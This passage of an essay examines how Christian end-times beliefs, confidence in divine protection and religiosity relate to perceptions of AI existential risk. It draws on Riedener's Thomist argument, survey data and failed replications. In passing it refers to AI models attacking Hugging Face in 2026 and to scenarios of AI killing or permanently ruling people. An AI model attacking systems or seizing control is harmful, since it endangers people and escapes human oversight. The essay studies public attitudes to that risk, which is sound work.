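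Riedener then considers whether extinction might be a special case. Perhaps God would not abandon creatures made in his image, or let them perish so soon after Jesus redeemed them, or perhaps the covenant with Noah protects them. He replies that if God has permitted all the misery people already know of, he might permit extinction too. He adds that the Bible contains more grim endings than promises of a boundless future, and cites Revelation 20, in which the nations gather for battle shortly before earth and heaven disappear.

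Riedener's first reply works against a general appeal to God's goodness, but it does not answer the argument from Christ's return. Extinction before that return would apparently contradict the creeds, which past wars and plagues never did, and Riedener does not discuss the creeds. The passage from Revelation does not help him either, because in it fire from heaven consumes the armies surrounding God's people. God brings about that ending, and the faithful are still alive when it comes.

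Riedener's argument for taking precautions is stronger. Besides the charge of pride, he gives two reasons why humanity would do a terrible wrong by causing its own extinction. One is that it would fail in its God-given purpose. He derives this from Aquinas's teaching that the duty to have children belongs to humanity as a whole, so a monk may remain celibate but the species may not end itself.

The other reason concerns the universe as a whole. Aquinas held that human beings are the only bodily creatures able to know God, and that this ability makes them his image. Without them, creation would lose its most valuable part. Riedener contrasts this view with standard utilitarianism. For Aquinas, a world of flourishing societies is better in kind than a world containing one lizard that feels a tinge of pleasure in the sun, while for utilitarians it is better only in degree.

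Riedener limits his argument to cases in which people cause their own extinction and no other higher intelligence replaces them. An AI system that killed everyone and kept running might therefore fall outside his main case. The charges of pride and total failure would still apply to the people who built it. It is less clear whether creation would have lost its most valuable part, and Riedener leaves open whether a more perfect form of reason might make the universe more valuable.

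A developer might plead that nobody intended harm. Aquinas is the source of the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits an action with a bad effect that the person foresees but does not intend, as when someone kills an attacker in self-defence. On Riedener's reading, Aquinas requires that the good be large enough, that the harm not be out of proportion to it, and that there be no safer way to achieve it. Aquinas also says that a person who kills by accident, without taking due care, is in a sense guilty of homicide. Riedener's example is a professor who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting.

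He believes that precautions such as safety research and international agreements would not seriously reduce the benefits of new technology. That is plausible for those measures, but less so for a long halt to AI development, which might delay treatments for disease. In that case, a company could argue that the risk was necessary, but it would also have to show that the benefits were in proportion to the risk.

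The company might also answer Riedener with a passage in which Aquinas says that bad consequences do not make an action worse if they follow from it only by accident and rarely. This would seem to cover an AI project with a 5% chance of catastrophe. Riedener replies that Aquinas's rule cannot be right, because throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they kill somebody below only 5% of the time. He explains that Aquinas lacked the concept of expected value, in which each outcome is weighted by its probability.

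Riedener does not regard this duty as a form of charity, because it forbids people to endanger others. A company could not make up for risking everyone's life by giving generously to the poor, and the duty applies equally whether the victims would die next month or in a thousand years. The same morality limits what people may do to reduce the risk. A utilitarian might have to kill an innocent scientist to make extinction less likely, but a follower of Aquinas may not kill, lie or steal to do so.

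### What partial confidence would change

The philosopher Dominic Roser has suggested that Christians may give up some control over events. Riedener considers such a middle position unstable. He thinks God's existence either leaves the need for caution unchanged or removes it entirely, and he cannot see why it would only reduce that need. Yet a believer can consistently hold a middle position by being fairly but not completely sure that God would intervene.

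Let r be the risk of extinction if God does nothing to prevent it, and let q be the believer's confidence that he would prevent it. The believer's estimate of the risk is then (1 − q) × r. With hypothetical values of 10% for r and 90% for q, the estimate is 0.1 × 10%, or 1%.

Being 90% confident that God would prevent extinction lowers a believer's estimate of the risk from 10% to 1%. But a 1% chance of losing eight billion people still equals, on average, eighty million deaths, more than enough to justify expensive precautions. The believer would need to be 99.999% sure to lower the estimate to one in a million. Wygnanski, who expects Christ to return, is not that sure, and neither was the essayist who assumed God would prevent extinction and then worried about having done so.

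The calculation also takes r as fixed, although confidence that God will intervene may change it. If believers with that confidence stopped supporting safeguards, and this raised r from 10% to 40%, the estimate would rise from 1% to 4%. Matthew 4 contains a warning against this kind of reliance. The devil takes Jesus to the top of the Temple and urges him to jump, quoting a psalm in which God promises that angels will catch the person who trusts him. Jesus does not dispute the promise, but he refuses because people must not put God to the test.

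Finally, r may cover different disasters. Suppose a 10% risk of existential catastrophe consists of a 2% risk that everyone dies and an 8% risk that AI kills most people or rules the survivors permanently. A promise that some people will survive applies only to the 2%. Even a believer who was certain of that promise would still face the other 8%.

The 2% would not necessarily disappear, either. God could keep the promise by saving a few thousand people from a disaster that would otherwise have killed everyone, and the total risk of catastrophe would still be 10%. To lower that total, a believer would need a promise that God will protect most people or keep them free, and neither the creeds nor the covenant with Noah contains one.

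## Whether end-of-world beliefs change how people see AI risk

Most believers have a rough idea of how the world will end, which may affect whether they see AI as dangerous and what they would do about it. Billet, White and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such ideas in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then surveyed 1,409 American adults. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before the main survey, which makes it harder to fit a theory to the results afterwards.

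### Five beliefs about the end

Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Matthew Billet, a psychologist now at the University of California, Irvine, and his co-authors considered this too crude, because some doomsday movements have started revolutions while others have waited quietly. According to Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, they designed a questionnaire that measures five beliefs separately:

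- how soon the end will come
- how far human beings will cause it
- how far God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the respondent has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

The questions about human and divine causes are separate, so respondents can agree with both. A Christian, for example, may think that people will wreck the world and that God will then end history. Most people in every religious group, and most nonreligious people, agreed that humans will play a part in the end of the world. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were the most likely to expect God to bring about the end, and the most likely to think it would lead to something better.

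The survey also included Catholics, Jews and mainline Protestants (members of older, often more liberal denominations). Overall, 28.9% of respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime (Felton, 2026, *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*). Older people were generally less likely to agree, except among evangelicals and Muslims.

In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet says that by the end of the world some people mean human extinction and some mean the collapse of civilisation, while others mean its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. Extinction and lasting collapse are existential risks, but a utopia would be the opposite of one. Someone who agrees that the end is near may therefore not agree with Hinton.

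### Seeing a danger, tolerating it and acting on it

Billet and his co-authors then asked each person about one of five randomly assigned categories of present danger from the World Economic Forum's list of global risks: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological category covered AI and disinformation. An even split would have put only about 280 people in it, and a person worried about fake news could have given much the same answers as a person worried about an AI takeover. The main results describe global risks in general, so they are indirect evidence about AI.

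Each person answered questions about how severe the risk seemed, how much of it they would tolerate despite the harm it might do, and whether they would support extreme action against it. Felton quotes the researchers' list of extreme actions: spending 10% of the country's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the current government and social order.

People who thought the end of the world was near saw the risks as more severe, and so did people who thought humans would cause it. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that both beliefs were associated with more support for extreme action. People who thought God or another supernatural force would cause the end supported extreme action less.

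This last result is the closest the survey comes to providential confidence, but it is easy to read too much into it. Neither UBC Psychology nor Petrova reports that people who expected a divinely caused end saw the risks as less severe. People may think a danger is grave and still oppose martial law. They may also expect God to end the world without expecting him to prevent the worst outcomes for humanity. A preacher such as Hutchinson can place AI in the end times without promising that God will spare people trouble from it.

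The study's choice of extreme actions also matters. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, Billet suggests that people who believe the end is in God's hands may be less motivated to support policies on climate change or other human-caused risks. That may be so, but he and his colleagues asked about measures far more drastic than most climate or AI policies, such as spending ten per cent of American GDP, about three trillion dollars a year, or overthrowing the government. Paul tells Christians in Romans 13 to submit to the governing authorities, so a devout evangelical has a religious reason to refuse to rebel whatever the danger. The same person might gladly support Amodei's outside evaluators.

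People who thought the end would ultimately be good were more willing to tolerate the risks. They also gave more support to extreme action against those risks, which puzzled the researchers, since people who welcome the end seem to have little reason to go to such lengths to prevent it. Neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking explained the result. One possible explanation is that two of the three actions, martial law and revolution, are themselves upheavals, and may appeal for their own sake to people who expect a better world to follow the collapse of this one.

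Billet explains the tolerance differently. He told DW that people who think they have a part to play in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can bear threats that distress others. Such a believer might take Christiano's forecast seriously, support precautions and remain calm, like Riedener's Christian driver.

### How much the survey can show

The associations are noticeable but not large. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. Knowing a person's end-of-world beliefs would reduce the typical error in guessing their severity rating by only about 8%, since the square root of the remaining 85% is 0.92. The article also reports that political conservatism explained less than 6%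 of the variation in end-of-world beliefs themselves, so that figure cannot be compared directly with the other two.

The survey also does not show that the beliefs cause the attitudes, because the researchers could randomly assign people a category of risk but not a belief about the apocalypse. The attitudes could influence the beliefs instead, since if Hutchinson is right about why people are turning to the Bible, fear of AI may persuade some of them that the end is near.

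A third factor could also produce both end-of-world beliefs and people's answers. Someone who deeply distrusts the federal government, for example, might be drawn to prophecies about wicked rulers and also reject martial law. The beliefs still predicted people's answers after the researchers controlled for conservatism, neuroticism, fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. This makes some rival explanations less likely, but the controls cover only the traits the researchers measured.

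The survey's date also matters, because people answered in mid-2025, a year before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and many of them may have thought of AI mainly as a source of fake images or lost jobs. Buddhists and Hindus were not among the groups, so the survey offers no evidence about people who expect the world to end and form again.

### Climate change and the Second Coming

Political scientists had suspected that Christians who expect Christ to return would care less about the planet's future. Barker and Bearce (2013), in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, made this suspicion precise with the concept of the "shadow of the future", which is how much people's expectations about later years affect their choices now. Measures against global warming cost money today but mostly benefit later generations. People who expect the present world to end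 fairly soon have less reason to pay for them, because they expect fewer generations to benefit.

In a survey used by David Barker and David Bearce, 56% of Americans said they believed that Jesus would return to Earth someday. Barker and Bearce calculated that this belief made people more than 12% less likely to strongly agree that the government should act on global warming. They concluded that some citizens resist such policies because they have shorter time horizons.

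In Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?*, the Christian writer Joe Carter criticizes the researchers' question. He points out that the return of Christ is in the Nicene Creed, so the question counts nearly every orthodox Christian in history as an end-times believer. He is right that it is too broad, because it groups premillennialists who expect the end within years with amillennialists who have no timetable. He also argues that Christians have the longest time horizon of anyone, because they expect to live forever in bodies on the earth. This argument is weaker, since a Christian who expects God to renew the earth may think it needs less protection in the meantime.

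*Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, a Religion Dispatches article by a researcher who had spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians, raised different problems. To agree with the survey's statement on global warming, people had to accept that warming is a problem and that government should act immediately to prevent devastation and catastrophic loss of life. Many interviewees distrusted government on any subject. All nine focus groups also thought scientists were predicting an apocalypse, and objected that the Bible, not scientists, foretells how the world will end.

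That second objection could easily apply to AI. When Hinton warns of extinction, a listener may hear a rival prophecy and reject it for that reason, without considering how AI systems behave in tests. Moore's approach might work better with such a listener, because he asks only whether the executives are telling the truth about losing control.

The interviewer found apathy in a small Pentecostal church whose pastor preached that the last days had arrived. One member said that the death of polar bears was part of the world ending "like it's supposed to", and that money for research was wasted. But most interviewees did not think that belief in Christ's return justified doing nothing. They had bank accounts and sent their children to college. Apathy seemed to depend more on how strongly people felt that the end had already begun than on whether they expected Christ to return.

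The Pew Research Center later asked better questions of a larger sample, 10,156 American adults, in April 2022. *How Religion Intersects With Americans’ Views on the Environment* found that 39% believed humanity was living in the end times. Of these, 51% called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62% of those who did not hold that belief. Among people who also expected the world to get worse until Jesus returned, the figure was 40%. These differences are in the direction Barker and Bearce predicted, though two-thirds of the last group still considered climate change at least somewhat serious.

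Politics made a much larger difference. Among evangelical Protestants, 17% of those who leaned Republican called climate change extremely or very serious, compared with 78% of those who leaned Democratic. When Pew's analysts held religion, age, education and other factors constant, Republicans were 54 percentage points less likely than Democrats to call it that serious. When they held party constant instead of religion, evangelicals were only 5 points less likely than people with no religion to say so.

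Black Protestants are the hardest group to reconcile with the theory that belief in the end times is enough to make people indifferent. Among them, 76% believed they were living in the end times, compared with 63% of evangelicals. Yet 68% of Black Protestants called climate change extremely or very serious, the highest share in any large Christian group, compared with 34% of evangelicals.

*An (Un)Holy Trinity* found a similar influence of politics, as differences in climate distress between believers and nonbelievers disappeared after controlling for left–right political orientation. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* calls the evidence on end-of-world beliefs and climate attitudes mixed, and cites evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a possible renewal. But the literature review in *Eco-anxiety, Psychology, and Theological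 Beliefs About Creation Among Clergy and Lay People* concludes that belief in divine control over the Earth's fate tends to reduce people's concern and willingness to act.

In a Pew survey, 29% of all evangelicals said that climate change was not a serious problem because God is in control of the climate. Since 38% had called it not too serious or not a problem, about three-quarters of the unconcerned evangelicals gave this reason. But they could choose several reasons, and Pew offered them the list after they had dismissed the problem. Some may have become unconcerned because they trusted God, while others may have already been unconcerned for political reasons and then found trust in God an appealing explanation.

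### From climate change to AI

The argument that people who expect the world to end soon care less about long-term risks applies poorly to AI, because an AI catastrophe could come much sooner than the worst effects of climate change. According to Religion Dispatches, about four in ten Americans expected Jesus to return by 2050. Someone with that expectation has less reason to worry about sea levels in 2100, but almost as much reason as an atheist to want to prevent an AI takeover within three years, which Christiano considers quite possible. Billet's results also go against the argument, since people who thought the end was near were more supportive of extreme action.

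American evangelicals may also divide differently over AI than over climate change. Some of their leaders have written to Trump about AI, so Republican churchgoers have less reason to dismiss warnings about it as a Democratic cause.

People's response to a danger also depends on the role they give it in their beliefs about the end of the world. Billet told UBC Psychology that belief in the Mark of the Beast undermined vaccination against COVID-19. People saw the mark in the remedy and refused it. A Christian who sees the mark in AI itself might support safeguards, whereas Thiel's reading gives him a reason to oppose them. The vaccine refusers, this Christian and Thiel all believe that the end may be near and that evil forces are at work, so a questionnaire about how near the end is and what will cause it would not distinguish between them very well.

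### The experiments on divine protection

Since surveys cannot establish causes, psychologists have also run experiments. The best-known are in *Anticipating divine protection?* (Kupor, Laurin and Levav, 2015), which tested the idea that people who think of God feel safer and therefore take more risks. Most of the participants were American volunteers online. In the first experiment, 61 people rearranged jumbled words into sentences. For half of them, some of the sentences contained words such as "divine" and "spirit". Everyone then rated how likely they were to take each of 40 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had seen the religious words averaged 2.61, and the others 2.32.

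Further experiments gave similar results. Reminders of God made people more likely to choose a task that supposedly might damage their eyes, for a 25-cent bonus. On a social network, more people clicked on a skydiving advertisement that began "God knows what you're missing!" than on one that began "You don't know what you're missing!" An advertisement about how to bribe people did worse when it mentioned God, so the effect seemed limited to risks that people did not consider immoral.

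In one experiment, people who had just read a short passage about God saw camping in the wilderness, skiing off marked slopes and riding a motorcycle without a helmet as less dangerous than other participants did. This lower sense of danger statistically accounted for their greater willingness to take the risks. In another experiment, reminders of God had an effect only on people who saw God as a reliable protector. If these results were sound, they would be the best evidence that confidence in God's protection lowers perceived risk.

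Gervais and colleagues (2020), in *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?*, repeated the first two experiments with 1,104 people, after consulting the original researchers and publishing their plan in advance. In the first, people who had seen religious words again took slightly more risks, but the difference was about a quarter of the original size and small enough to be due to chance. In the second, which asked people about a recreational risk they had been considering, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction. People who believed in God responded no differently from people who did not. In the old and new data combined, the results were about eleven times more likely if religious reminders had no effect than if they had one.

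The volunteers were apparently paying attention, because they made a well-known reasoning error that Gervais and colleagues had tested for as a check. The original samples of 61 and 202 people were small, and small samples often produce exaggerated effects. Gervais and colleagues did not rule out a very small effect, and they did not repeat the experiments on perceived danger or on people who see God as a protector. Another team repeated one of the other experiments and got results that contradicted the original.

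This failure weakens the case that religion makes people reckless, but it is little evidence about AI either way. Kupor, Laurin and Levav also found that reminders of God discouraged immoral risks, and many believers would consider it immoral to endanger everyone's life. Seeing the word "divine" for a few seconds is also a very weak substitute for a lifelong conviction that Christ will return before humanity can die out.

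### Concern without action

Belief in God's control may also make people less likely to act on a danger without changing how dangerous they think it is. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment on climate change that supports this. Half of the participants read a passage that presented God as the ultimate controller of the world, and the other half read about why astronomers had stopped classing Pluto as a planet. Participants then rated how well adjectives such as "controlling" and "caring" described a god, and said what they intended to do for the environment.

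Belief in climate change predicted environmental intentions less well among people who saw God as more controlling. Of two people equally convinced of the problem, the one who thought God controlled events would be less likely to act on it. If the same is true of AI, a Christian might accept everything Moore says about the AI companies and still do nothing. This would also fit Billet's finding that people who expected a divine end gave less support to extreme action. However, the experiment measured intentions, and people often don't act on their good intentions about the environment.

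Religious belief can also encourage action. Eom, Tok and colleagues, in *Religion, environmental guilt, and pro-environmental support*, ran three studies with 1,970 American Christians. Those who believed in stewardship tended to feel more guilt about the environment, while those who believed in a controlling God tended to feel less. A Christian can hold both beliefs, and what the preacher talks about may partly determine which comes to mind first. In Pew's survey, 80% of religious Americans agreed that God gave humans a duty to protect the earth. Guilt is a less useful motive for action on AI, though, because only a few thousand people train the most powerful models, whereas almost everyone who drives a car adds to global warming.

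None of these experimenters varied people's confidence in God's providence. A direct test could randomly assign Christians to read either Wygnanski's argument that humanity might destroy itself or the forum reader's argument that it cannot die out before Christ returns. Researchers would then ask separately how likely AI is to kill everyone, how likely it is to kill most people or rule the survivors, and whether governments should require outside evaluators in AI companies. If the forum reader's argument lowered only the first estimate, participants would have understood that it rules out only extinction. If it also lowered the second estimate and support for evaluators, they would be taking more reassurance from it than it justifies.

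However, reading a single page of theology might not change anyone's mind. *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs* reports six studies in which people's general beliefs about the world were associated with how threatening they found a pandemic. When the researchers tried to shift those beliefs experimentally, people's sense of the threat stayed the same, though the researchers suggested that stronger and longer interventions might work. To test this for AI, researchers could survey members of several congregations about AI risk before and after a series of sermons on the end times, and do the same at similar churches whose pastors preached on something else.

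## What surveys show about religiosity and attitudes to AI

Few researchers have asked people both how they think the world will end and what they think of AI. Many more have studied how attitudes to AI relate to religiosity (how religious a person is, measured by belief, practice or the importance given to faith). Some find that religious people are more afraid of AI and others that they trust it more, but much of this apparent conflict comes from comparing answers to different questions. For example, a churchgoer can ask a chatbot for advice every day, object to sermons written by AI and have no opinion about an AI takeover.

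### How worried the public is

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, whatever their religion. In June 2025 Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) reports that 57% of them rated AI's risk to society as high, while 25% expected great benefits. The share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, according to the Pew results in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*.

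Concern about AI can mean many things, however. In *Study Report*, a study for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate their concern about 16 possible dangers of AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The typical person's average rating was 2.63. People worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. On average they were somewhat concerned about superintelligence, but less than about those three, and they worried least that AI systems themselves might suffer. High concern about AI's effects on society was expressed by 55%, compared with 35% for its effects on their own lives.

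People who worried about one danger tended to worry about the others too. A single factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers, so general unease about AI probably explains much of what people tell pollsters. A high concern score does not show that someone shares Christiano's fear of a takeover, because the person may have had a bad experience with a scam.

### Anxiety and a sense of threat

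*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys in which more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI. In Chile, researchers compared religiosity with anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 people. In the United States, they asked 411 religious people how much they saw AI as a threat. The US result therefore compares more devout believers with less devout ones and does not show how either group differs from atheists.

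A link of this kind can be real but very weak. In a sample of 1,021, a correlation of only 0.06 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) would be statistically significant by the usual test, yet religiosity would then account for less than half a per cent of the variation in people's anxiety. The surveys are better evidence of the link's direction than of its importance. Believers who feel threatened by AI may also fear for jobs, human dignity or faith itself rather than for survival.

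Travis M. found no effect of religiosity on overall concern about AI. He put twelve traits into one statistical model, including age, sex, education, income, politics, knowledge of AI, religiosity and spirituality. Women were slightly more concerned than men, and people who rated themselves as more spiritual were slightly more concerned than others. None of the other traits made a noticeable difference. Together the twelve traits explained 8% of the variation in concern. In a sample of 403, twelve traits unrelated to concern would explain about 3% by chance, so the true figure is probably nearer 5%.

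The result for spirituality does not necessarily contradict *God or the Machine?*. Many religious people also call themselves spiritual, and a model that includes both traits estimates the effect of religiosity among people who are equally spiritual. If devout people worry more because of a spiritual outlook that they share with some people who never go to church, the model will attribute the worry to spirituality and show no separate effect of religiosity. Travis M. did not test why spiritual people might be more concerned.

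### Playing God and preaching with chatbots

*God or the Machine?* tested three possible reasons why the more religious people in its American sample viewed AI more negatively. The first was moral progressivism, since people who are more religious are often less progressive. The second was the belief that God created human beings in his image, which might make a machine that imitates them seem offensive. The third was an aversion to playing God, the feeling that some interventions in nature are not for human beings to make. The paper concluded that social identity and moral attitudes to interfering with nature may help to explain the link.

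The aversion to playing God is a popular form of the objection to hubris that Riedener and the Canadian Muslim editors make. It also appears in older polling on other technologies. Pew Research Center's *About eight-in-ten White evangelical Protestants think this use of brain chips* reports that about eight in ten of this group saw using implants to improve people's thinking as meddling with nature.

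People who object to AI on these grounds need not believe it is dangerous. They might oppose superintelligence even if engineers could prove it safe, and might take little interest in a flaw in an ordinary system that does not seem to imitate God or human beings. It is also uncertain whether the objection leads to the dislike of AI or the reverse, because the researchers measured everything at one time. Someone who already dislikes AI may be quicker to agree that its makers are playing God.

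Polling on American Christians agrees with *God or the Machine?*, though it covers broader worries. In January 2024 the American Bible Society surveyed 2,506 adults, according to Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence*. Practising Christians and people who often engage with the Bible were more likely than the general public to say that AI would do more harm than good, as The Christian Post's *Practicing Christians, Scripture engaged more skeptical of AI than general public* reports. The survey was done before AI agents could do much on their own, so it is weak evidence of how these groups view the dangers that alarmed people in 2026.

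In September 2025 Lifeway Research, a Southern Baptist polling organisation, surveyed 1,200 Protestant churchgoers online and 1,003 pastors by phone. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity* reports that 61% of the churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, including 67% of those with evangelical beliefs and 55% of the rest. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that Baptists (62%) were more likely to be concerned than Methodists (48%), and that people who attend worship one to three times a month were more likely to be unconcerned than weekly attenders.

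Churchgoers were almost evenly divided on whether pastors may use AI to prepare sermons, with 44% approving and 43% opposed. Religion Unplugged's *Young Urban Pastors More Likely To Use AI* reports that 58% of evangelical pastors and 51% of mainline pastors were concerned that God shares his word through people and that AI is not a person. Mainline pastors were more worried about plagiarism, by 65% to 56%. These objections concern worship and honesty, so they don't show whether a pastor agrees with Christiano about an AI takeover. A pastor who agrees with him might still use AI to prepare sermons.

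### Why religious people may also trust AI

Religious people ask AI chatbots for moral advice more often than others do. Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 in September for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*. They asked how often each person prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, on scales from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). The correlation between religious practice and seeking this advice was 0.31 in March and 0.33 in September, so practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people sought it.

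The link remained when the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social class and politics. Each extra point of religious practice was associated with a score 0.30 points higher on the chatbot scale. If this relationship is linear, someone who prays and attends services every day would score 1.8 points higher than a similar person who never does either.

Zheng and colleagues explain this mainly by a habit of seeking advice. Religious people are used to consulting clergy, scripture and one another about right and wrong, and those who practised more also sought moral advice more often from 13 sources unrelated to religion or AI. This habit accounted for about 70% of the link in March and 45% in September. A belief that chatbots are trustworthy moral authorities accounted for a little over a fifth each time. The researchers had also expected religious people to be open to AI because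 of their belief in objective moral truth, tendency to see minds in things or deference to authority, but none of these explained the link once they accounted for advice-seeking.

In the September data, the link between religious practice and asking chatbots for moral advice was stronger among people who had easy access to other sources of such advice. Religious people therefore seem to consult chatbots in addition to those sources, not because they have no one else to ask.

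Zheng and colleagues suggest that the same features of religion that make believers wary of chatbots may also make them open to chatbots' advice, through different mechanisms. They tested only the openness, but *God or the Machine?* makes the wariness plausible. A believer may think that no company should build a rival to humanity and still ask a chatbot whether to forgive a brother. This matters for existential risk because general unease about AI may do little to stop people from relying on it.

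Surveys about AI and religious advice show a similar contrast. Church Times reports that 73% of the Americans in Pew's 2025 survey opposed any use of AI to give religious advice. Christianity Daily's *Half of practicing Christians trust AI for spiritual growth* reports on a November 2025 survey of 1,514 American adults by Barna, a Christian polling company, which found that 48% of practising Christians trusted AI to help them grow spiritually. The two questions differ, since a Christian who uses AI to find Bible verses might trust it for spiritual growth and still not want it to advise anyone about God.

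Some studies outside the United States have also linked religiosity to trust in AI. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, which covers Poland and the United Kingdom, reports that more religious people were more willing to trust AI. Fel and Kozak (2025), of the Catholic University of Lublin in Poland, found that Christians had moderate feelings about AI that were slightly more positive than negative, while non-believers had the most varied and intense feelings. In Chile, which like Poland has a Catholic majority, religiosity was associated with anxiety about AI. Belonging to the same church does not seem to lead people to the same attitude, though the findings may also differ because trust, emotion and anxiety can vary within the same person.

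### Does thinking about God make people accept AI?

A well-publicised set of experiments seemed to show that religion itself makes people more open to AI. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 people. Participants prompted to think about God were more willing to consider recommendations from AI, on matters ranging from films to dental treatment. Karataş and Cutright's explanation was that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers. They also included data on 53,563 people in 21 countries who could take financial advice from software.

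A year later, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely repeated the original study's five online experiments and found almost no effect. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, classes the replication as failed and lists correlations between 0.00 and 0.03, which account for less than a thousandth of the variation.

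In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) suggested that the effect could change with how well participants followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. The second is plausible, because ChatGPT had become famous in the meantime and more people had opinions about AI. But an effect that depends so heavily on such conditions is weak evidence about believers in general. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, so some version of the effect may still hold. Gervais and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the experiments on religious reminders and risk-taking. In both cases, a brief prompt to think of God did little.

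This failure does not affect the correlations that Zheng and colleagues found, since praying over a lifetime is quite different from briefly thinking about God. But it removes the best experimental evidence that religious thoughts cause people to trust AI.

### Age, sex, education and politics

A link between religion and attitudes to AI could come entirely from other differences between religious and nonreligious people, a problem statisticians call confounding. In the United States, for example, women are on average more religious than men and more worried about AI. *Americans’ Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026), published by The Washington Stand, the news site of the evangelical Family Research Council, cites polling in which 68% of women and 58% of men said that AI was moving too fast.

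Suppose that 60% of women and 50% of men are religious, and that religion has no effect on whether people say AI is moving too fast. Of 100 women and 100 men, 110 would be religious, and 63% of them would say it was moving too fast, compared with 62% of the other 90. Sex would therefore create a gap of only one percentage point between religious and nonreligious people. That is too small to explain the 12-point gap that Lifeway found between churchgoers with and without evangelical beliefs, but it could account for a very weak link of the kind that large samples can detect.

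Education could matter more for the Lifeway result. Among its churchgoers, 67% of those with some college education were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 56% of those with a bachelor's degree, a gap almost as large as the evangelical one. If churchgoers with evangelical beliefs are less likely to have finished a degree, education may explain part of the evangelical gap. Lifeway's figures cannot separate the two because they compare churchgoers on one characteristic at a time. More educated adults have also heard more about AI. In Pew figures repeated by New Space Economy (2025), 60% of adults with postgraduate degrees had heard a lot about it, compared with 38% of those with no more than a high school education.

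Age can distort the comparison in either direction. Older Americans are more religious and have heard less about AI. Among those aged 65 and over, 32% had heard a lot about it, compared with 62% of those under 30. In Pew's survey, young people were much more likely than old people to fear that AI would erode human abilities, so a survey that asked only about that fear would make religious people look calmer than their faith makes them. When Lifeway asked about AI and Christianity instead, the oldest churchgoers were the least likely to be unconcerned.

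When Zheng and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income, class and politics, the link between religion and asking chatbots for moral advice shrank by 6% to 26%, depending on the sample and the measure of religiosity. They did not adjust for sex or race. Women have heard less about AI than men, so adjusting for sex might have strengthened the link. Black Americans, who are more religious on average than white Americans, are slightly more likely to have heard a lot about AI, so adjusting for race might have weakened it.

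Accounting for politics greatly changed the survey results on climate change, where party made a far larger difference than religion. Politics seems to matter less for attitudes to AI so far. Travis M. found that being conservative or progressive did not predict overall concern, although conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and biased systems. He collected his data before the Hugging Face attack and the 2026 election campaign, and AI could still become a partisan issue. If it does, a later poll might seem to show a religious difference that is really political, because white evangelicals are mostly Republican.

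AI may also influence religiosity. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023) reports an experiment in which 1,400 people read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences. Reading about AI weakened their religious conviction more, at least for the moment. If living with AI makes some people both less religious and more comfortable with the technology, those who remain devout will seem more anxious about AI by comparison, even though their faith did not cause the difference.

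### Extinction and regulation

There is much less survey evidence on the questions closest to existential risk. Pollsters have asked Americans about extinction and about slowing AI, but they seldom seem to publish the answers by religion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July 2026, broken down by party, age and use of AI. PRRI's *Darkening Mood and Shifting Political Loyalties Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2026), from an institute that specialises in religion and politics, has chapters on immigration, trust and foreign policy but none on AI. The study by Billet and his colleagues comes closest, but it combined AI with disinformation and covered global risks in general.

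In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, 48% wanted much more regulation of AI and 27% wanted somewhat more, 75% in all. About 70% of American adults identify with a religion. Even if all of the other 30% wanted more regulation, the remaining 45 points would have to come from religious people, and 45 is 64% of 70. So at least about three in five religious Americans want more regulation, whatever a breakdown by religion would show.

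The same reasoning fails for smaller groups. Evangelicals make up less than a quarter of American adults, so 75% support overall is compatible with almost any level of support among them. People who want more regulation also don't necessarily want a halt. Some of them may want labels on fake videos, which would not stop a company from training a system it cannot control.

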